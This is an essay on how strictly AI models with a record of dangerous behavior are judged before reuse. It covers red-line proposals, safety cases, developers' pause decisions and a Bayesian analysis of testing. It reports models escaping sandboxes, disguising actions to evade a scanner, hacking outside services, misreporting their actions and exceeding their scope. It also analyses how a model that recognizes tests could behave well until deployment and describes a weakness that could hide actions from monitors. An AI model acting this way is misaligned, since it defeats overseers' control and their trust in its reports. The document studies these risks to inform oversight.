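# Raising the burden of proof for AI models with a record of dangerous behavior

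## What it means to raise the burden of proof after a violation

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a chatbot or a software agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by itself. Developers test models before releasing them, and many decide in advance what a model must never do. Some models break these rules, for example by escaping a closed test environment or telling a user that they have finished work they never started. The developer can then pause the model, retrain it, add safeguards and announce that the fault is gone. Someone, such as an executive, a safety board or a regulator, must decide whether the model may return to use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a decision. The company paused access to a long-running model after failures its tests had missed, and restored limited access once it had built new tests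 and monitoring.

A natural proposal is to hold a model with a record of dangerous behavior to a stricter standard than a model without one. But "stricter" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

### Capability, propensity, line and record

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in almost the same words. A model needs a capability to get through a hole in a company's network, but it shows a propensity if it goes through unasked because the assigned task was hard to finish honestly. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a real model that OpenAI decided not to release, where the complaint was about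 conduct rather than skill. According to the report, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission.

Propensities are awkward to measure because, unlike a capability, a tendency such as caution can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test item a band on a scale from −3 to +3 and expect a model to answer well only if its tendency lies inside the band. An AI rater that judged 8,374 of their items without seeing the intended bands reproduced the band exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. This gives an idea of how rough the instruments still are, though it does not measure any particular model.

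A behavioral line is a kind of conduct that a developer or regulator has declared unacceptable in advance and that triggers a pause, a withdrawal or a review if it occurs. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, lists nine candidates, including an AI system copying itself, breaking into computer systems and posing as a human. Russell and his colleagues distinguish these from limits on what people may do with AI. They want each line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but concede that some of their examples fall short.

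Some published "red lines" limit ability instead of conduct. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of international meetings of scientists, includes both kinds. It limits conduct by forbidding AI systems to take actions that unduly increase their power, and it limits ability by holding that no system should be able to copy itself without human approval or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. A model could breach a limit on ability just by being capable enough, even if it had never misused that ability.

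A record is one or more established crossings of a behavioral line, in testing or in real use. A model has a record if its developer confirms from logs that it left the test environment, but not if a user merely suspects it of lying and nobody can verify it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses "misbehavior" only for models that intentionally pursue goals their developer did not want, which excludes ordinary bugs. Establishing a crossing doesn't require proof of intent, since logs can show that a model left the test environment long before anyone knows why. A model with no known crossing counts as clean, even if nobody has examined it closely.

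*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes a "background check" for models, in which evaluators for American defense and intelligence agencies would look specifically for evidence that a model is unreliable, such as attempts to disable oversight or sabotage a task. Such a check could uncover a record of dangerous behavior, but how to respond to that record is a separate question.

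### Four demands in one phrase

"Burden of proof" sometimes refers to who has to prove their case. It then determines whether a model stays in use until a regulator demonstrates that it is dangerous, or stays out of use until its developer demonstrates that it is safe. IDAIS puts the burden on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross red lines, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof.

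People also use the phrase to mean how probable it must be that a model is safe. A model is flawed, in this sense, if it still has the propensity that would lead it to cross the line in use. The acceptance threshold is the highest probability that the model is flawed at which the decision-maker will still release it. Published figures tend to cap the probability of a disaster instead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), for example, gives an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Either kind of figure is easy to convert into the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, that a flawed model would cause one with probability 1 in 100, and that a sound model never would. The regulator can then accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance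 that the model is flawed.

How much evidence it takes to get below that figure depends on how suspicious the decision-maker was to begin with. A month of good test results may be enough for a model that gave little cause for suspicion but not for one that gave more.

The burden of proof also determines which side loses when the evidence leaves doubts unresolved. Buhl and colleagues place it on the developer, treating a system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. If unresolved doubts instead left the model in service, even a very strict threshold would have little effect, at least where tests end without a clear answer.

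### More evidence, or a stricter threshold

The central distinction is between needing more evidence to meet a threshold and having to meet a stricter one. With the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,000, a model with no violations might start out under light enough suspicion that a month of good results brings it below the threshold. A model that broke out of its test environment in the spring starts out under heavier suspicion, so the same month of results leaves it above the threshold and its developer has to produce more evidence. Once the developer has done so, the decision-maker treats the model like any other. On this reading, the record increases the amount of evidence needed but doesn't change the threshold.

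The alternative is to set a stricter threshold for release. The decision-maker might release a model with no record once the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls to 1 in 1,000, but require 1 in 10,000 for any model with a record, however much evidence has come in.

The two rules can lead to different decisions about models that are equally likely to have a flaw. Suppose one model has a record and another is clean, but after all the tests, and after full allowance for the past, the best estimate for each is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a flaw. A rule that only asks for more evidence would allow the release of both, while a rule with a stricter threshold for models with a record would allow the release of only the clean one. Someone who favors holding back the other model needs a reason besides the likelihood of a flaw, which is the same for both. There may be such reasons, such as deterring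 careless developers, but the fact that the model misbehaved before is not enough, because the estimate already accounts for it.

A violation can reveal how much damage a flawed model would do, as well as how likely a flaw is. If a regulator had assumed that a flaw would end in disaster with probability 1 in 100, and a breakout shows that the probability is 1 in 10, then the tolerable chance of a flaw drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, even though the regulator accepts the same overall risk as before. This change corrects the estimate of what the model can do rather than penalizing its record, so it should apply equally to a model with a clean record that could do the same damage.

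Developers' public wording mostly fits the demand for more evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as holding back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. This later statement concerns OpenAI's models in general, whether or not they have a record of dangerous behavior.

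### Safety cases, and what is left to raise

Developers usually show that a system is safe with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a case into objectives (such as keeping a risk below some limit), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker rules on it. The developer has to explain why the results show that the system is safe enough, so test results or a checklist of good practice alone are not a safety case.

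For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe three main lines of argument. The developer can claim that the model is too weak to cause catastrophic harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it will not use its abilities in that way. A violation weakens all three, though not equally. If a model has escaped a test environment, the developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do so. The developer can still argue from safeguards, but only if they are not the ones that failed. The escape is also a counterexample to the claim that the model will not act this way, so the developer must show that retraining has corrected the behavior. The developer therefore has a harder case to make even without a special rule for models with a record.

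Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI tend to cover only the moment of release. The developer calls the system safe because testers could not find a problem with it, whereas aerospace safety cases are based on engineering decisions throughout the design, with testing as one step among many. This criticism seems especially apt for a model returning to use after a violation. Good test results after a repair don't explain how training produced the dangerous propensity, and a safety case covering the system's whole life would be expected to include that explanation.

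*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that every developer of high-risk AI should have to make a showing of this kind. Regulators would name the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and the developer would have to prove that its activities stay below it. The paper's thresholds, offered only as illustrations, are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. The paper takes the approach from fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

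If developers must already prove that any model is safe before it is used, a violation can raise the burden of proof only by changing what evidence is required or the threshold it must meet. It cannot shift the burden to the developer, who already has it, or make the default stricter, since an unproven model already stays out of use.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals had eroded on earlier flights without a disaster, and Feynman argued that past luck guarantees nothing unless engineers completely understand the fault. Wasil and colleagues do not apply this argument to AI models with a record, but if it were applied, the developer would have to explain the violation as well as provide a longer run of clean tests.

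The proposal offers little support for setting a stricter threshold as a penalty for a past violation. Its limits vary with the kind of harm, and an AI-enabled biological attack is equally bad whichever model helped with it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, bases the required level of safety on what humanity needs for its protection, which also gives no obvious reason to vary that level with a model's past.

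Where developers do not carry the burden of proof from the start, a violation could shift it onto them. This might be the largest change for a developer used to releasing models on its own judgment.

### Consequences of a crossing in the red-line proposals

The people who have proposed behavioral lines have written much more about preventing violations than about what should happen after one. IDAIS would make access to global markets depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit, to prevent the development or deployment of systems that breach the lines. Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum list fines, liability and automatic shutdown, and warn that overly punitive measures could limit innovation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories that seeks an international agreement by the end of 2026, envisages national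 bodies that license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties for violations.

None of these proposals sets terms on which a model may come back. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD site, comes closest. It sends developers who cannot prove compliance "back to the drawing board", which implies a second attempt, presumably under the same requirement as the first. But these developers have failed to prove safety in advance, which is not quite the same as having a model that has already crossed the line. The post also says that developers of many current language models probably could not supply the proof on the first attempt.

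Some of the campaigners acknowledge that the question of how to respond to a crossing is still open. A research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, also titled *AI red lines*, includes what key actors should do after a crossing in its list of unanswered questions, and suggests responses ranging from taxes to severe protective action. Futurism reported that an IDAIS statement called for agreement on the lines and on what to do when a system crosses them. Agreement on the lines themselves is still incomplete. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) cautions that the lines it lists do not represent a full consensus among participants.

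### The closest published statement of the rule

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) seems to be the closest anyone has come in print to describing a higher burden of proof after a violation. It adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It calls for a formal process for authorizing redeployment, with extensive testing that ideally involves outside auditors, and "an extremely high bar" for any model demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure. If the fix is not robust, it says, the developer should consider retiring the model. It adds that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases, such as a base model that seeks power once it has access to outside resources.

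O'Brien and colleagues go further in one of their invented scenarios, in which a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power for its own task. The developer shuts the model down entirely, cancels planned retraining, and refuses to bring back earlier models until it knows whether they could do the same. It also presses other companies not to release any new model trained with more than 70% of the offending model's compute until a suitable test for such behavior exists. The developer is counting one model's record against similar models with clean records, which makes much more sense if the record is evidence about a way of building models than if it is a mark against one model.

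This differs from the rule at issue, because an "extremely high" bar need not be higher than the bar for an equally powerful model with a clean record. The authors attach no number to the bar and don't specify whether they want more evidence or a lower tolerated risk. They apply it to models capable of catastrophe, which may include models with clean records. They also recommend the bar more than they argue for it. Nobody appears to have published a full argument for holding a model with a record to a stricter standard than an equally capable model without one, so supporters have to build that argument from probability theory and from how other institutions treat people with past violations.

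## What developers required before models that crossed a line were used again

No published rule says what a model with a record of dangerous behavior must show before it is used again, so the best guide is what developers have required in practice. OpenAI faced this question repeatedly in 2026, and press reports and its own posts describe four of its decisions in enough detail to compare.

### The long-horizon model

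The model that OpenAI paused and later restored was designed to work alone for very long stretches. In May 2026, OpenAI had announced that the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a barrier in their sandbox, an environment for running code that is closed off from outside systems, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI recounts that in an internal test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The public instructions for the task called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox so that it could post them there. On another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions, and when a scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing until the scanner no longer caught it. It told the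 user that it was getting around the scanner, and said the same in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also retrained the model after finding that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It added a monitor that tracked the whole session instead of judging each action alone, and that could pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past episodes of the model's misbehavior with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. The company restored limited internal access on its own judgment. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since then and was already adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less.

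This evidence is weaker than it may sound. OpenAI doesn't give the number of episodes or the share of bad actions caught, and it warns in a footnote that the model would not necessarily try the same thing twice, so a replay without bad behavior doesn't prove much. The actions that weren't caught are more informative. In one episode the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to computing resources that belonged to other employees. In another it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI may be right that these actions were minor, but they suggest that the model still did things nobody had authorized, at least if the replay used the retrained version, which the post leaves unclear. OpenAI seems to have let the model return because a monitor was now in place, not because the tendency had gone.

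### The model behind the Hugging Face intrusion

A day after OpenAI published that account, it announced a much worse incident. Two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI called "even more capable". The unnamed model did most of the hacking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of OpenAI's reports. The model was for internal research and about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. During an internal test of hacking skills, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared company service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training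 for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into four other services, which the company did not name.

OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. It also immediately paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company fairly quickly restored a narrower, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each halted workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

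A spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described a review with external advisors, overseen by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike helped with the investigation. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, published their own reports on what had happened, but OpenAI decided which models could run again.

OpenAI offered no test that would return the quarantined model to use. Neither OpenAI's August post nor its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, sets terms for ending the quarantine. OpenAI never meant to release the model, so it presumably lost little by giving it up. The quarantine is therefore weak evidence of what the company would require before again using an offending model that it wanted to sell.

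GPT-5.6 Sol is a more revealing case because OpenAI had already released it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI argues from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. It appears to have kept Sol in service on that basis, though it locked away another model that took part. Sol still tended to misbehave. In a later test modeled on the incident and run without those safeguards, it went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

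### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI next paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, which can take millions of actions that no person checks one by one. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

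Astra had taken no part in the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a wider tightening as models grow more capable, not just a reaction to the breach.

Before resuming, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For a single training run, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates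 that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The largest run restarted on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI had planned to study the models' behavior in smaller runs in the meantime, but *Path to Astra* gives no score the models had to reach before the large run could go ahead. The conditions it describes for that run mainly concern the security of the training environment.

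The second pause began within a month. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's report, an agent training on search tasks exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped all training and testing of its most capable models.

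Press reports disagree about when the pause began. An OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the restart on October 1, 11 days after training stopped, so the pause began on September 20. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, gives the same date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, perhaps because it dropped the zero from "20".

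OpenAI announced its conditions for resuming only a few days before it did so. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), internal testing had to be secure enough to contain the models, and the company had to be monitoring them live. To check the first condition, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired what they found and restarted, on the grounds that the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from the monitors. This is a fairly modest claim, because it leaves open a route that is difficult to exploit, and these models are good at difficult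 tasks.

Outsiders had a limited role in the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

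Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. It had disclosed in July that its Claude models broke into three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests. Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's training pauses, these measures applied to a kind of work and not to the particular models that had misbehaved. Anthropic was under no standing promise to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company had once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February.

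### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but scrapped the launch after the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two internal evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One evaluation measured whether the model stayed within the scope it had been given, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a balance between a model that works through a task independently and one that takes shortcuts to an easy answer, which people in the industry call "laziness". A developer that trains hard against laziness may end up with a model that exceeds the scope it was given.

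Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI applies this bar, which Jain described as particularly high, to any model it releases to users, whether or not the model has a record of dangerous behavior. Whether this model had such a record is debatable. It scored worse than its predecessor, but that counts as crossing a behavioral line only if OpenAI had ruled out the conduct beforehand rather than just wanting less of it.

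OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, the network before the later training that shapes its conduct. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that future versions of GPT-6 will use the same base, that the company will look for the root cause of the problems, and that it will use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. Reusing the base makes good sense if the later training introduced the fault. If the base model contributed to it, however, some of the suspicion carries over to the next version, even though that version has a new name and no violations. Finding the root cause would help settle which is true. Engadget describes the investigation and the new training as parallel plans and doesn't suggest that the training has to wait for the investigation's result.

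### OpenAI's rules after November

By the autumn OpenAI had improvised responses to several violations. Its post of November 18, 2026, comes closest to writing them down as a rule. The post divides a model's life into research in closed environments, practical use by employees, and release to the public, and it requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI states that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

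Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, it has to pass tests of its behavior and of how easily monitors can detect misbehavior from its reasoning and actions. Some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of work in Codex to measure the model's general tendencies. Every advanced model goes through these reviews. 日本時事新聞 goes through the post stage by stage and mentions no separate process for a model that has already crossed a line, so a model returning from a pause would presumably go through the same reviews as a new one.

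OpenAI's other proposals are just as general. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before "any" frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on December 1, describes a plan under which all developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their systems exceed an agreed capability limit. The plan does not specify the limits or how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate.

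### Whether the offending models faced a stricter test

Of the models in these cases, only the long-horizon model clearly had to pass a test because of what it had done. OpenAI tested it on episodes from its own past, which a model with a clean record would not have had. This fits the demand for more evidence. There is no sign that OpenAI also lowered the probability of a flaw it would accept. If anything, its decision to return the model to use after a replay in which unwanted actions still got through suggests that it tolerated some flaws.

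Even this difference may not last. Once a developer has turned an incident into a test, it can run that test on every model it builds, as OpenAI did when it tried Astra on tasks modeled on the Hugging Face intrusion. The developer first tests the model that misbehaved, then routinely tests later models. After a few rounds of this, it needs as much evidence to use a model with no record of dangerous behavior as it needed to reuse the one that misbehaved.

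The training pauses mostly delayed models with no known violations. Astra was delayed both because of its own abilities and because of an intrusion it had nothing to do with. The stronger evidence of alignment that OpenAI began to require in August also applied to all the company's models. Its strictest security rules cover Astra and models built for cyber work, so they depend on what a model can do. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the more damage a model could do, the less likely it must be to have a flaw, whatever its past. The intrusion prompted OpenAI to tighten its rules, but a model's own record did not determine how strict the rules were for it.

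Spreading the burden this way is sensible, because if one model breaks out of a sandbox, its developer learns something about the sandbox and training methods that its other models share. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical developer reasoned similarly when it held back earlier models until it knew whether they could do the same. But this makes the cases look more like a rule for developers with a record, and they offer little support for a rule aimed at individual models with one.

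The incidents shifted the burden of proof, at least for a time. Before July, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every research workload that used tools, and this work went ahead without anyone having to justify it. After the intrusion, the company stopped the riskier workloads, and each had to qualify before it could resume. In all of these decisions, though, the developer that had to meet the burden of proof also decided whether it had been met. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to change this by barring OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party.

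### Evidence about safeguards and evidence about the model

Most of the evidence that let work resume concerned the safeguards. The replayed episodes measured how well a monitor caught the long-horizon model, and the September red-teaming measured how well the research environment held. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face intrusion against its new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in that replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, a run continued for hours after the first alert. OpenAI now says staff can stop a model 35 seconds after the order.

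None of these figures measures what a model tends to do. OpenAI also gathered evidence on that, through the tests it derived from the long-horizon model's failures and the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on. This evidence led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. When OpenAI allowed a model or a training run to resume, it relied heavily on better containment and monitoring. Four decisions by one company are too few to establish a policy, but they fit OpenAI's description of its approach. It says that during research it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitors, because it can't yet rely on a model's good conduct to prevent harm, and that conduct counts for more as the model gains wider access.

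Relying on safeguards can be rational. The regulator in the earlier example could accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Suppose a monitor stops nine disasters in ten. A flawed model is then a tenth as likely to cause one, so the regulator can accept a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw. A model with a record of dangerous behavior and a 1 in 200 chance of a flaw would fail without the monitor but pass with it, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

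The weak point is the figure of nine in ten. A replay shows how well a monitor catches misbehavior that the developer already knew about and had in mind when building the monitor. It is less informative about what the model will try next. This problem is greatest for a model with a record of getting around controls, such as the long-horizon model, which disguised its actions from a scanner. That record is a reason to doubt both the model and the estimate of how well the next scanner will work.

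## How a past violation changes the evidence needed

Asking for extra evidence about a model with a record, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model, rests on the intuition that a model that has crossed a line once is more likely to be the sort that crosses it. Probability theory can turn this intuition into an argument and help estimate roughly how much extra evidence is enough. The reconstruction below uses textbook probability and invented numbers.

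### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. If a model has a 5% chance of being flawed, the odds that it is flawed are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule then takes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the assessor's probability, before seeing the evidence, that the model is flawed. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is flawed than if it is sound. If flawed models produce a result 20 times as often as sound ones, the assessor multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by 20. If flawed models produce it a tenth as often, the assessor divides the odds by 10. If both produce it equally often, the odds don't change, even if the result looks alarming.

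The case for requiring more evidence of safety from a model with a record of dangerous behavior assumes that flawed models behave dangerously more often than sound ones. A violation therefore has a likelihood ratio above one and raises the probability that the model is flawed. Clean test results lower that probability, but each clean result of a given quality divides the odds of a flaw by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. A model that starts with higher odds of a flaw therefore needs more clean results to reach the same threshold.

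Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to dispute its inputs: how much more likely a flawed model was than a sound one to commit the violation, how suspicious the assessor should have been beforehand, or whether further clean results keep lowering the odds that the model is flawed.

The closest published calculation concerns models in general, not models with a past violation. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. They start with a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once it is in use. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a random 1% of tasks, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A clean run would therefore lower the chance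 that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve safety case, and they spend most of their analysis showing how it can fail.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being flawed and will accept at most 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The assessor runs test batteries, each of which gives the model many opportunities to commit a violation. The model passes a battery if it commits none. A flawed model has a 10% chance of passing, and a sound model always passes. A pass therefore divides the odds that the model is flawed by 10.

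A model with no past violations starts at 1 to 19 odds (5%) of being dangerous. Passing one test lowers the odds to 1 to 190, or about 0.5%, which is low enough for the model to be used.

Another model is identical except that it has broken out of its test environment, which a flawed model is 20 times as likely to do as a sound one. The breakout raises its odds of being flawed from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of 51%. Passing one test battery lowers that to 9.5%. A second pass lowers it to 1.04%, just over the limit, and a third lowers it to 0.1%. This model therefore has to pass three batteries, while the model with no breakout had to pass only one.

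The gap between 1.04% and 1% is not very important. On a logarithmic scale, a likelihood ratio of 20 cancels the clean results of about 1.3 batteries. The difference is two batteries only because the example counts whole batteries. The example also leaves out any repair, which might lower the odds before testing begins.

A more serious problem is that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a flawed model that passed one battery has the same one-in-ten chance of passing the next. That is a reasonable assumption if the model passes by luck, but not if it passes because it can tell that it is being tested.

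### When a flawed model recognizes the tests

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a flawed model recognizes every battery and behaves well throughout. Otherwise it passes each battery with probability 0.1, as before. A flawed model therefore passes the first battery with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a pass divides the odds that the model is flawed by about 5 instead of 10. Each later pass reduces the odds by a smaller factor than the one before.

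| Batteries passed | Clean model, no recognition | Model with a record, no recognition | Clean model, recognition possible | Model with a record, recognition possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 51% | 5% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.99% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.04% | 0.57% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.53% | 9.6% |
| Any number | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | never below 0.52% | never below 9.5% |

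The clean model still barely qualifies after one battery of tests, but the model with a record never qualifies, however many times the battery is repeated. Repeated testing rules out flawed models that fail to recognize the tests, but not those that recognize them, and a violation makes it 20 times as important to rule those out. A developer who responds to a violation by running the same tests ten more times gains almost nothing over running them three times.

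The developer can make the tests harder to recognize or look for a different kind of evidence, such as a long stretch of closely monitored ordinary work. With harder tests, the model with a record gets below the 1% threshold only if a flawed model has less than about a 1% chance of recognizing every battery, whereas the clean model would qualify even if that chance were as high as 19%. To lower the probability that the model with a record is flawed from 9.5% to 1%, the other evidence would have to be a little more than ten times as likely from a sound model as from a flawed one that recognizes the tests. Examining a model's internal workings might provide such evidence, but Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced AI could learn to defeat this inspection too, though perhaps less easily than it could defeat a standard benchmark.

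Their own analysis lets the misaligned assistant choose how often to misbehave. If it always knows whether it is in a test, it behaves until release, so the tests provide no evidence about its conduct afterwards. If the tests are perfectly realistic, its best plan is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A clean run then lowers the assessor's probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, compared with 1 in 20,000 in the naïve case. Realistic tests still help when they fail to catch the assistant, because one this cautious would write insecure code only about ten times in its 10,000 uses.

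Some assistants fall in between and only sometimes get a clue about whether they are being tested. If real use often contains a sign that no test could contain, a misaligned assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that sign, and extra tests never catch it. If instead tests often contain a sign that they are tests, the assistant takes the absence of that sign as evidence of real use. It then misbehaves in the tests that lack the sign, so running more tests can expose it. Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as basic illustrations and caution against drawing real risk figures from them. But the models undermine the common assumption that more testing always helps, and asking for more clean results from an AI model with a record of dangerous behavior relies on that assumption.

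### Measurements of test recognition

Researchers mostly measure test recognition by counting how often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, mentions that the model may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports several such counts. For one, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol use simulated tools to continue 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models.

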